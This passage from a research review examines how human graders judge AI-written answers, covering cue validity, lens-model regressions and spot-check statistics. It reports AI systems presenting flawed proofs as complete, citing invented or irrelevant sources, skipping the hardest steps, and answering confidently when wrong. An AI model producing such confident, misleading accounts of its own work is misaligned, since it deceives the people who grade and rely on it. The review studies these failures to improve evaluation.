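In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 American adults online. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

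In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates were only slightly better than chance. They rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 59 or 60 percent of the time, while the models' internal probabilities ranked such pairs correctly 75 to 78 percent of the time.

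In the second experiment, with 179 other participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The simplest explanations, with a median of 9 words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Each question appeared about equally often with each type of explanation, and the model's answer stayed the same, so neither length nor wording could indicate correctness. If either affected readers' estimates, readers were relying on a cue with no validity.

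Readers relied on length. They were more confident after long explanations than after short ones (Bayes factor 25), and more confident after short ones than after the barest ones (Bayes factor over 100). A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. It measures the strength of the evidence, so these figures don't show how much confidence rose with length.

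Longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent of the time with the shortest ones. The Bayes factor of .23 is moderate evidence for no difference.

Readers also trusted answers more when the model sounded sure. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers were using the wording in the same way, but in those cases it was a valid cue.

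The models are old, and they answered only 50 to 63 percent of the chosen questions correctly because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. Readers may have been overconfident overall partly because they reasonably assumed the models would be as accurate as such models usually are. That doesn't explain the effect of length, since the same questions appeared at every length.

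A bigger limitation for grading panels is that these readers knew so little about the subject that they could hardly check the answers and had few cues other than surface ones. When they chose a different answer from the model's on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) also reports that users failed to distinguish fluent false text from true text, rating the false text 6.28 on average and the true text 5.78 (p = .43). This shows poor discrimination, but measuring how much weight users gave to fluency would require comparing fluent text with clumsier versions of it.

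### Why medium-length errors were the easiest to spot

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* tested a newer model, GPT-5, on short exercises in critical thinking, such as deciding whether a statement depends on a given assumption. Twenty-four professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and logistics judged whether each of 15 outputs was correct. Seven were wrong because the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning before it. The table gives the study's estimates in percent.

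| Length of output | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5 | 75.5 | 71.5 |
| Medium | 54.2 | 45.8 | 81.1 |
| Long | 30.7 | 69.3 | 79.5 |

When the model was wrong, readers judged correctly about 25 percent of the time with short outputs, 54 percent with medium ones and 31 percent with long ones. They accepted wrong outputs most often when those were short, which would not happen if they simply trusted longer outputs more. They accepted correct outputs more often than wrong ones by 35 points at medium length and 10 points at long length, but accepted short wrong outputs slightly more often than short correct ones. Length seems to have affected whether readers noticed errors more than how inclined they were to agree.

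The way the researchers made the errors may explain this. To catch an error, a reader had to notice that the conclusion contradicted the steps before it. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A very short output may contain too little reasoning for the switch to stand out, and a reader may lose track of the argument by the end of a long one. The study can't test this explanation, partly because longer outputs also took longer to read.

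The pattern may not be real, either. The seven wrong outputs were split across three length groups, so each group had only two or three, and each exercise appeared at only one length. One unusually obvious mistake could have produced the peak at medium length. The 95 percent intervals for rejecting wrong outputs are wide and overlap (36 to 71 percent for medium, 17 to 49 for long). They may also be too narrow, because the statistical model allowed for differences between questions but not between participants. The longest output had 150 words, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with two-page answers.

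### Credit for dense answers and long reference lists

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academics evaluated four chatbots' answers to 23 prompts over three rounds. Two analysts from the same research team judged the answers themselves, then looked for patterns in the evaluators' scores and comments. The analysts concluded that the evaluators treated dense text and a large number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant.

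On a question about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but the analysts did not find Gemini's answer correspondingly better. They thought its references gave only an illusion of validity, but the evaluators didn't always object to them. Another question was about a UNESCO charter the researchers had made up. Gemini correctly said that the charter did not exist but then listed changes to it anyway, and no evaluator reported this. Elsewhere, one evaluator called an answer "too brief" although the analysts considered it clear and complete.

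The evaluators also sometimes criticized answers that had credible references, and they often disagreed with one another about the same answer. In the lens model, this would lower consistency (R_s) as well as matching.

The study is qualitative and very small. Oliveira and colleagues did not estimate how much an extra reference or an extra hundred words raised a score. The evaluators were researchers in communication technology, but they judged answers to prompts ranging from the Olympic Games to Portuguese health policy, so they were educated non-experts on most of the topics.

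Their forms also asked about more than correctness. Depth was one criterion in the first round, so an evaluator who gave a dense answer a high score for depth may have been following instructions. The clearer mistake is that evaluators sometimes confused correctness with depth.

### Misled by polish, or following the rubric?

Suppose a rubric allots 70 points to correctness and 30 to clarity, and two graders score the same two wrong answers. Each gives the tidy answer 30 points in total and the untidy one 10. The first grader gives both answers 0 for correctness, but gives the tidy one 30 for clarity and the untidy one 10. The second gives both answers 10 for clarity, but gives the tidy one 20 for correctness and the untidy one 0. A regression on total scores would assign tidiness the same weight for both graders, even though it misled only the second about correctness.

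Many studies of experts have this problem because they record only an overall preference. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 357 clinicians put their own medical questions to pairs of models and chose the response they preferred, 1,571 times in all. A regression predicted these choices from a rating for each model and from differences in style. When one response had more bold text by one standard deviation, the odds that a clinician chose it nearly doubled (coefficient .631). More lists reduced the odds by about a third. Headers and citations had no clear effect.

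These estimates describe how heavily clinicians weighted cues when choosing which response they preferred, not when judging correctness. Of the 153 choices with a written reason, about a third cited depth and detail and about a fifth cited accuracy. A clinician who wants a usable treatment plan may reasonably prefer the more detailed of two correct responses. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure clinical correctness, so the study cannot rule out that clinicians favored persuasive wrong answers.

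Preferred responses were also longer, with a median of 4,386 characters versus 3,804. Length had no clear effect once the regression included the other features, and Wu and colleagues infer that length adds little to perceived quality. This inference is too strong, because the regression also gives each model its own rating. If clinicians preferred some models partly for their longer responses, those ratings would include that preference, and the regression would show little separate effect of length.

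Clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds evaluating each pair of responses. A typical pair had about 8,000 characters, or roughly 1,300 words, which would take about five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. This suggests that many clinicians did not read everything, although some may have read the text as it appeared on the screen. Clinicians working this quickly would probably notice formatting, such as bold text, before an error, such as a wrong dose.

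### What researchers reward in cited answers

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) estimated similar weights for scientists who chose between AI answers to research questions. They used two existing collections, SciArena, with 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA, with 169 from a pool of 31 annotators who had or were working toward PhDs. The figures are percentage-point changes in the probability of choosing an answer when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation.

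| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| Diversity of cited sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | – | −10.1 |

The two estimates for length differ sharply. Hou and colleagues suggest that differences in the annotators, procedures and answers are responsible. The regressions also differ, because only the one for SciArena accounts for which models wrote the answers. All of ResearchQA's comparisons are between the same two models, so if annotators preferred the wordier model for some other reason, that preference would appear as an effect of length. The figure of 21.4 points is therefore poor evidence that researchers reward length itself.

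The regression holds the diversity of sources constant, so an answer with more citations tends to cite the same sources repeatedly. The negative weight on citations therefore doesn't mean that researchers dislike them. The original analysis in *SciArena* (2025) found a small positive coefficient for the number of citations (.039) and a clear preference for citations that supported the text they were attached to. In *OmniScientist* (2025), evaluators of literature reviews consistently preferred responses with more citations, and the report describes the number of citations as almost decisive when one response had far fewer. One losing review cited only five papers, which may be a real defect that the evaluators were right to penalize.

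Researchers in ResearchQA also marked down citations with no matching entry in the reference list. Readers can spot this without expertise, and it can be a sign that the model invented the source. So experts do not reward every feature that makes an answer look scholarly. But as with the clinicians' choices, neither collection records which answers were correct.

### Does expertise protect graders?

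The studies so far have either tested experts in the subject or used an answer key, but none has done both, so they can't establish how heavily graders rely on cues that have lost their validity.

| Study | Readers | Correctness known? | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Lay adults | Yes | Effect of length on confidence |
| *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* | Professionals from various fields | Yes | Error detection by length |
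| Oliveira and colleagues | Academics, mostly outside their field | From the analysts' review | A qualitative pattern |
| Wu and colleagues | Clinicians | No | Cue weights for preference |
| Hou and colleagues | Researchers | No | Cue weights for preference |
| *OmniScientist* | Evaluators of literature reviews | No | Preference |

Bower and colleagues' evaluators gave false details less credit when they knew more about the subject, which suggests that knowledge should help. However, Steyvers and colleagues found no clear benefit among people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable. With GPT-3.5, these people ranked a right answer above a wrong one 60.0 percent of the time, compared with 57.9 percent for the others. But they counted as more knowledgeable if they thought they would get over half of the questions on a topic right, which is far below professional expertise.

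In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians rated diagnoses by language models, and specialists in a case's field gave nearly the same average accuracy ratings as other physicians (a difference of less than 0.2 standard deviations). Specialists could still have been better at the task, because a group that scores right diagnoses high and wrong ones low can have the same average as a group that gives everything a middling score. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated the same answers to patients' questions, but the physicians rated qualities such as medical accuracy, while the laypeople rated ease of understanding and trustworthiness. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the rating forms as easily as from expertise.

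Mathematics offers a more encouraging example. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), judges labeled AI-written proofs correct or incorrect, with no credit for clarity. They also had to justify each verdict in writing, which makes it hard to pass or fail a proof on style alone. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) lists the human judges as 90.4 percent accurate. For a proof in ordinary prose, the reference verdict usually comes from another expert, so this figure may partly measure agreement between experts. It also doesn't show whether the judges' errors were mostly accepting polished but wrong proofs.

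The closest match to a grading panel is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), in which 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a model's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They adopted correct advice 77 percent of the time when it had a supporting citation, compared with 34 percent when it didn't. But they resisted wrong advice only 35 percent of the time when it had a supporting citation, compared with 92 percent when it didn't.

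Medical training did not stop physicians from accepting wrong answers that seemed well sourced. But the physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so the citation was not purely a surface cue. Physicians already inclined to believe the answer may also have been more likely to see support in the source, in which case the citation did not persuade them.

The figures also don't show that relying on the citations was a mistake. Suppose a physician and the model disagree and one of them is right, and let p be the share of such cases in which the model is right. If the reported rates apply, the physician ends up with the right answer in .77p + .35(1 − p) of the cases with a supporting citation and .34p + .92(1 − p) of those without one. The two are equal when p is .57. When p is higher, physicians get more right answers by responding as they do to a supporting citation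 than by responding as they do without one, even though they accept more of the model's errors.

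## Which cues still separate correct machine answers from wrong ones?

A cue should help separate correct machine answers from wrong ones if a system can produce it more easily when it is right than when it is wrong. Agreement with a reference table is one such cue, because the table exists independently of the answer and a language model can't easily make a wrong dose match it. Neat formatting and the number of technical terms are weaker cues than the correct use of those terms, because a model can produce them just as easily in a wrong answer.

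Applying the test to data means comparing how often a warning sign appears in wrong answers and in right ones. If it appears in 30 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, seeing it triples the odds that an answer is wrong. An answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong is then 75 percent likely to be wrong. If the sign is absent, the probability that the answer is wrong falls only from 50 to 44 percent. Most of the cues below likewise provide stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than that it is right.

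Much of the recent evidence comes from mathematics, where experts have refereed AI-written proofs in detail.

### Contradictions and numbers that don't add up

An explanation that contradicts itself contains at least one false statement. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions in explanations that GPT-4o wrote for 12 factual questions, with one explanation defending the right answer to each question and another defending the wrong answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half.

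The sample is so small that all three contradictory explanations would be wrong 11 percent of the time even if contradictions had nothing to do with correctness. The researchers got the wrong explanations by asking the model to defend a wrong answer, which may produce more contradictions than a model's own mistakes do. The other nine wrong explanations were consistent, so a grader looking only for contradictions would have missed three quarters of the errors.

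Readers don't always act on a contradiction, either. In the experiment that used these explanations, participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 percent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it didn't. Each explanation was a single paragraph that required no special knowledge.

Arithmetic is the easiest check of this kind. Suppose an answer gives the dose for a 60 kg patient as 15 mg per kilogram a day, and then as 300 mg four times a day. The first comes to 900 mg a day and the second to 1,200 mg. Anyone can find this mismatch in under a minute, though it takes a pharmacist to decide which figure is right.

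Mathematicians have similar checks. For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), about 30 experts refereed 39 proofs that four AI systems had written for ten unpublished research problems, without knowing which system had written which proof. Seventeen passed with minor revisions or none, and the other 22 failed. The first page of one failed proof contained two inequalities that could not hold at every size, because multiplying all the lengths in the problem by c multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵.

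A small slip can invalidate a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error that invalidated one argument and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

An apparent error in a machine answer may come from the grader's copy. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a review of an earlier set of OpenAI proofs. The reviewers thought one formula had success and failure swapped, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

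### How much a spot check can find

When an answer is consistent, the grader has to check its claims against something outside it. If a fraction p of the claims is false and the grader checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is about 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Share of claims that are false | 5 checked | 10 checked | 20 checked | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
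| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 230 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 45 |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | 11 |

If 5 percent of the claims in a very long answer are false, checking ten of them gives a 40 percent chance of finding a false one. For an answer with 40 claims, two of them false, the chance is 44 percent. At six minutes per claim, ten checks take an hour and 45 take four and a half hours.

The table's figures also hold only if the grader recognizes every false claim checked. If the grader recognizes only 70 percent of them, the chance of finding a false claim in ten checks falls from 40 to 30 percent. Expertise therefore helps in two ways, since an expert checks claims faster and misses fewer false ones.

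A spot check that finds no errors is only limited evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose half the answers in a set contain no false claims, and in each of the others 5 percent of the claims are false. If ten claims from one answer check out, there is still a 37 percent chance that the answer is flawed. If 20 percent of the claims in the flawed answers were false, the chance would be only 10 percent. Spot checks are therefore better at catching answers with many errors than answers with one serious mistake.

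Proofs often belong to the second kind. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of the First Proof submissions, after excluding the system with the most errors. Referees found 24 errors in the 13 flawed proofs, just under two per proof. If a proof has 60 steps and two errors, checking ten random steps finds an error only 31 percent of the time. A grader with an hour would do better to check the steps the conclusion depends on.

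### The hardest step

The First Proof referees repeatedly found that the AI systems wrote out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. One rejected proof was generally clear but spent a long time on easy material. At the main difficulty, it gave a vague paragraph claiming that the result followed from standard arguments, which were not enough.

A skipped hard step is still a reasonably good sign that a machine answer is wrong. A model can write the easy parts whether or not it has solved the problem, but if it hasn't, it must either omit the hard part or write something false there. Judging by the quality of the prose, however, would often have misled the referees. They found one proof "not well written" but mathematically complete, and another correct even though it was far too long and relied on an undefined term.

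To use this cue, a grader has to know which part is hard. In the earlier simvastatin answer, the hard part is whether taking the drugs twelve hours apart solves the problem, which the answer never explains.

AI tools don't yet reliably find the flawed step in a proof. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) asked several models about a flawed proof in a 1985 economics paper by Jean Tirole. Each model first replied that the proof was correct. Once a person pointed out the suspect step, the models could follow the objection and do the algebra.

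Missing steps also produce false alarms, since a good writer may skip a step that readers can fill in. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge marked three AI-written proofs as missing a case because a longer human proof covered it. Two experts found all three proofs correct.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish confirmed errors from unfilled gaps and from omissions that a reader can easily repair. Two reviewers found no error in one OpenAI proof, but one wanted minor revisions and the other wanted major ones because the analysis was too compressed to verify. A grader who must record "correct" or "incorrect" has no good way to score such a proof, so a panel may want a third option for answers it could not check.

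### Answers to a slightly different question

Some wrong answers are sound but address a different question from the one asked. One First Proof submission proved a weaker theorem than the one posed. Another rested on an invented definition of the central concept. A third applied a theorem as if its conclusion held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning it can fail on a negligible set. This last proof was presented as complete and unconditional, and according to the report, the error would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate.

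A grader can look for mismatches by listing the conditions in the question and checking the answer against each one. For the pharmacist, these might be the patient's age, kidney function and other drugs. Making the list takes a few minutes, but if the answer leaves out a condition, the grader needs to know the subject to tell whether the omission matters.

Even with formal verification, a person still has to check that the right statement was proved. Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, can confirm that every step follows from the one before, but only for the statement someone has encoded in it. About 42 percent of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a full Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the encoded statements matched the original problems.

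In empirical research, the mismatch is often between the evidence and the conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. It had six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

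The agents handled the engineering without human help and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers objected to what the papers concluded from those experiments. One agent tried a few signals that might reveal when a model's data had changed, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The other paper studied five personality traits that appeared hand-picked, and gave little justification for the small size of its training dataset.

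The reviewers also gave the papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity, so these were not polished papers hiding bad science. They do show that competent engineering doesn't guarantee a sound conclusion. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew an AI had written the papers and because they had answered the same questions in their own way. But the AI reviews that the agents requested raised many of the same objections, including one about the hand-picked traits. Those AI reviews may still be poor at telling good papers from bad, since there were only two papers, both bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would look just as accurate.

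Readers need a good grasp of research methods to notice that six tests can't establish a general negative, and they need to know the field to judge whether the traits were a fair selection. The original authors had spent months on these questions.

### Whether the source supports the sentence

Any AI system can add a reference to a sentence, but it can't make an existing source support a false claim. Kim and colleagues tested whether this limit helps readers. In August 2024, they showed 308 American adults responses from a fictional AI system called Theta. Each person answered eight two-option questions, and Theta was wrong on half of them. The researchers independently varied whether a response included an explanation and whether it included three clickable sources. The table gives the percentage of cases in which participants agreed with Theta.

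| Response | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| With both | 79.9 | 76.9 |

When participants saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

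Right and wrong answers were equally likely to have sources, so the presence of sources did not indicate correctness in this experiment. The content of the sources probably did help. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, participants who clicked on at least one ended up with the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who clicked on none. Participants chose whether to click, so greater care among those who clicked may explain some of the difference. Those who clicked spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes versus 1.1), and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source.

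Graders can't count on sources being real, relevant and mostly accurate, as they were in the experiment. The First Proof referees flagged two kinds of citation problem, one associated with correct answers and the other with wrong ones. The counts below come from the report's summary of these flags, plus one invented theorem that the referees described separately.

| Problem | Among 22 failed proofs | Among 17 passed proofs |
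|---|---|---|
| Citation wrong, irrelevant or invented | 10 | 3 |
| Relevant work not cited | 5 | 10 |

Bad citations were about 2.6 times as common in failed proofs. The most blatant one cited Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper for a theorem equivalent to the whole problem, but the paper contains no such statement. A grader could discover that by opening the paper, but would need more expertise to notice that a relevant source proves less than the answer needs. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* also reports this second fault from the project's first round.

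Missing citations, however, were more common in proofs that passed. A likely reason is that some of them closely followed published work without crediting it. One adapted a recent paper almost line by line, down to its labels. Following a valid proof makes an answer more likely to be correct, so a panel should not treat this kind of missing citation as a sign of error, though it should penalize it as poor scholarship if its rubric covers that.

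These counts are small, and the same referees judged both the citations and the proofs. In several cases the proof failed because of the bad citation, so the link between bad citations and failed proofs would probably be weaker for citations that support minor points.

### Asking the same question again

Anyone with access to a model can ask it the same question again, even without expertise in the subject. If the model recommends stopping simvastatin in one answer and continuing it in the next, at least one answer is wrong. In an earlier study with 16 participants, Kim and colleagues saw people use consistency between answers as a cue. One participant noticed that ChatGPT gave two different years for Tesla's first car, asked further questions and reached the right answer. Others became more confident when ChatGPT repeated itself.

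That confidence is often misplaced. Suppose a model reliably answers 70 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, guesses on 15 percent, and gives the same wrong answer every time on the other 15 percent.

- A single answer is wrong 22.5 percent of the time.
- If five answers to a question all agree, they are wrong 18 percent of the time.
- If the five disagree, the model is guessing, and any one of them is as likely to be wrong as right.

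Disagreement among repeated answers is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is only mildly reassuring. Repeating the question more times barely helps, because the model makes some errors every time, and these keep the figure above 17 percent.

Using different models can help if they make different mistakes, but they may share some. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of a number theory conjecture that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checking by three AI systems found no error in an early draft, although it contained one that affected three places. If each round had an independent 30 percent chance of finding the error, all twelve would miss it only 1.4 percent of the time. So the error was probably hard for all of these systems to see. (The paper promotes the checking tool that did find it.)

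An AI checker's approval can still be informative. *QED* (2026) reports that its system for generating and checking proofs accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and that experts accepted all 17. With so few cases, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could be as high as 16 percent. The checker was also very selective, and this result doesn't show how many correct proofs it rejected.

### When a model expresses doubt

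Models used to express uncertainty very rarely. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026) quotes an evaluation of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 709 graduate-level mathematics problems, which found that the models "almost never expressed any form of uncertainty", even when completely wrong.

Some newer systems do admit gaps. The First Proof report describes five submissions that acknowledged being incomplete, and the referees rejected all five. Half of the other 34 also failed, compared with 56 percent of all 39. An admission was therefore a strong warning in this set, but a submission without one was only slightly more likely to pass than the average submission.

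Three of the five admissions came from a system whose developers reported technical faults during the test. One sign of these faults was that the system's coordinating software had inserted disclaimers, so some of the admissions may not have come from the language model. This matters little to a grader if the disclaimers are accurate.

Readers can spot an admission of a flaw in seconds, but only a specific admission helps them separate correct answers from wrong ones. "The proof does not show that these conditions hold" identifies a gap that a correct proof wouldn't have, whereas a model can attach "consult a specialist" to any answer. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats without rethinking their methods. A reviewer described one of the papers as so heavily hedged that it was hard to tell what the agent had done.

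Wording that matched the model's internal confidence helped readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study. Whether the two match depends on the model and its instructions, so a panel has to check this for each system. Incentives also matter. First Proof introduced negative scores for wrong answers in October 2026 to encourage systems to withhold doubtful proofs, but one entrant, built on the model Kimi K3, still made major errors in every submission.

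### Do content cues weaken as models improve?

A skeptic could argue that content cues will also stop indicating correctness, as headings have, because better models will contradict themselves less and cite real papers, and their remaining mistakes will be harder to find. The invented example below follows a check that flags 60 percent of an older model's wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones.

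| Model | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | Correlation between flag and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 50% | 60% | 86% | .52 |
| Newer, equally visible errors | 10% | 60% | 40% | .42 |
| Newer, subtler errors | 10% | 30% | 25% | .18 |

The check loses validity in the second row only because errors are rarer, and in the third row also because they are harder to see. The skeptic is therefore right that a content cue can weaken, but even in the third row, a flagged answer is two and a half times as likely to be wrong as an average one.

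First Proof's results allow a rough comparison across model generations. In the first round in February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. In June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five of ten new problems. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of another ten, and a system combining it with other models solved nine (First Proof, 2026). The problems differed each time, so some of the gain could reflect easier questions.

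Citations also improved. In June, the referees found citation problems in nine of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten proofs. In October, they judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten. Seven of Astra's proofs were correct, so a grader who failed every proof with inadequate citations would have rejected at least three correct ones.

Errors may also become less decisive as a sign that an answer is wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports nontrivial mistakes, which experts confirmed, in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, but the main conclusions survived revision. Finding a mistake in one of these papers would not have helped a grader distinguish it from the others by whether its main conclusion was true, though it would have mattered a great deal in judging whether the proof was correct as written.

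Finally, a grader can use content cues only if the text is clear enough to follow. In October, even the best system received negative average scores for a third of its responses, and First Proof describes exposition as generally weak. Some of the manuscripts OpenAI released that month were worse. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that one mathematician called some of them "AI garbage", while another expected most of the results to be correct or fixable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible, so he could not have identified the hard step or checked whether the model had skipped it.

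## How can a grading panel measure the shift in its own data?

A hospital can't learn from published studies whether polish misleads its own graders, because a cue's validity depends on the model and the questions, and its utilization depends on the graders. A panel can estimate both by grading a set of answers in the usual way and separately establishing whether each answer is correct. This means running two small lens model studies, one on human answers and one on AI answers, and comparing the results.

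### Collecting the answers and a key

People and the model should answer the same questions. If the human answers came from last year's staff exam and the machine answers came from questions doctors now ask a chatbot, any difference in validity might be due to the questions. The panel should use the model and prompt it expects to see in its ordinary work, and collect several answers to each question. Graders should know as much about who wrote an answer as they normally do. If they normally don't know, the panel should mix the two sources in random order and remove anything that identifies the writer.

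The answer key has to be independent of the panel's scores. Building it from known results or program tests takes the least work, and verifying answers by hand takes the most. If the pharmacist needs a morning to verify one answer, checking 200 answers from each source would take 400 mornings. Most panels will therefore have to choose questions with known answers, such as drug interactions that a reference work has settled, and verify only a small sample by hand to check the key. But the model may have learned the published answers in training, so the results may not carry over to new questions.

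The 31 studies that Kaufmann and colleagues pooled used very different keys. Some compared judgments with bankruptcies or the results of coronary angiography. In another, 13 physicians judged the severity of heart failure, and the key was a single physician's judgment. The correlation was .62, but it could reflect habits that the physicians shared as easily as accuracy.

Random mistakes in the key make every cue look less valid. If half the answers are correct and the key mislabels a random tenth of all answers, each correlation with correctness shrinks by a fifth, so a validity of .40 appears as .32. Mistakes that favor long answers are worse, because they can make length look valid when it isn't.

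### Coding the cues without knowing which answers are right

The panel can draw up a list of cues by asking its graders what they look for. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) collected such explanations from people who had judged whether a person or a model wrote a short self-description. One had noticed repetition that made the text sound "lifeless and robotic". But explanations are a poor measure of how much weight a cue gets. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a judge's reported weights can differ from the estimated ones because the judge lacks insight, is inconsistent, or meant something other than what the analyst measured.

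A program can count words, headings and glossary terms. Content cues should be recorded by a coder who knows the subject but doesn't know which answers are correct or how the graders scored them. A coder who knew that an answer was wrong might search it harder for misused terms, which would make that cue look more valid than it is.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) used blind coding to find out which cues models mentioned when they judged whether a portrait was real. The coder saw neither the true answer nor whether the model had got it right. Because the coder was one of the models being tested, the researchers also compared its results with those of a simple keyword program.

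Even a blind coder can accidentally build the criterion, whether the answer is correct, into a cue. Suppose the cue is the share of sampled claims that pass a check. If the sample includes the final recommendation, the cue partly measures correctness itself, and its validity will be high because of how it was built. The coder should leave the recommendation out and sample at random from the other claims.

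### Fitting the regressions

For each source, the analyst fits one regression that predicts correctness from the cues and one for each grader that predicts that grader's scores from the same cues. With five graders and two sources, that makes twelve regressions. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that most lens model studies report judgments aggregated across judges, but a panel should not average its scores before fitting the regressions. If one grader rewards length and another penalizes it just as strongly, a regression on their average scores will show no weight on length, although both graders rely on it.

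The analyst then calculates the terms of the lens model equation for every grader and compares them across the two sources.

| Change from human to machine answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| R_e falls but G stays high | The listed cues are less informative, but the graders' relative weights still suit them |
| G falls | The graders' weights no longer suit the answers |
| R_s falls | The graders are less consistent, or they rely more on cues missing from the list |
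| C falls | Whatever the graders notice beyond the list helps them less |

Since none of these terms measures leniency, the panel should also compare what share of the wrong answers each grader passes from each source.

### The three-cue example with machine answers

The grader in the earlier example achieved .56 on human answers. Suppose the panel now analyzes machine answers to the same questions and finds that longer answers are slightly less likely to be correct, that terminology is unrelated to correctness, and that the checked claims are as informative as before. The grader's weights haven't changed. The figures are again invented, the cues are uncorrelated and C is zero.

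| Cue | Validity in human answers | Validity in machine answers | Grader's weight | Product for machine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | .40 | −.20 | .50 | −.10 |
| Terminology | .40 | .00 | .40 | .00 |
| Share of sampled claims that survive a check | .50 | .50 | .40 | .20 |

The products sum to .10, which is the grader's achievement on the machine answers. Predictability is R_e = √(.20² + .50²) = √.29 = .54, and consistency is still .755, so G = .10/(.54 × .755) = .25.

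Achievement has therefore fallen by .46. If only predictability had changed and G had stayed at .98, achievement would have been .98 × .54 × .755, or .40. By this calculation, .16 of the loss comes from the cues being less informative and .30 from the mismatch between the grader's weights and the new validities. The split depends on which change the analyst makes first, but mismatch accounts for most of the loss in either order. If G falls to .25 first, while predictability stays at .755, achievement drops to .14, and mismatch accounts for .42 of the loss.

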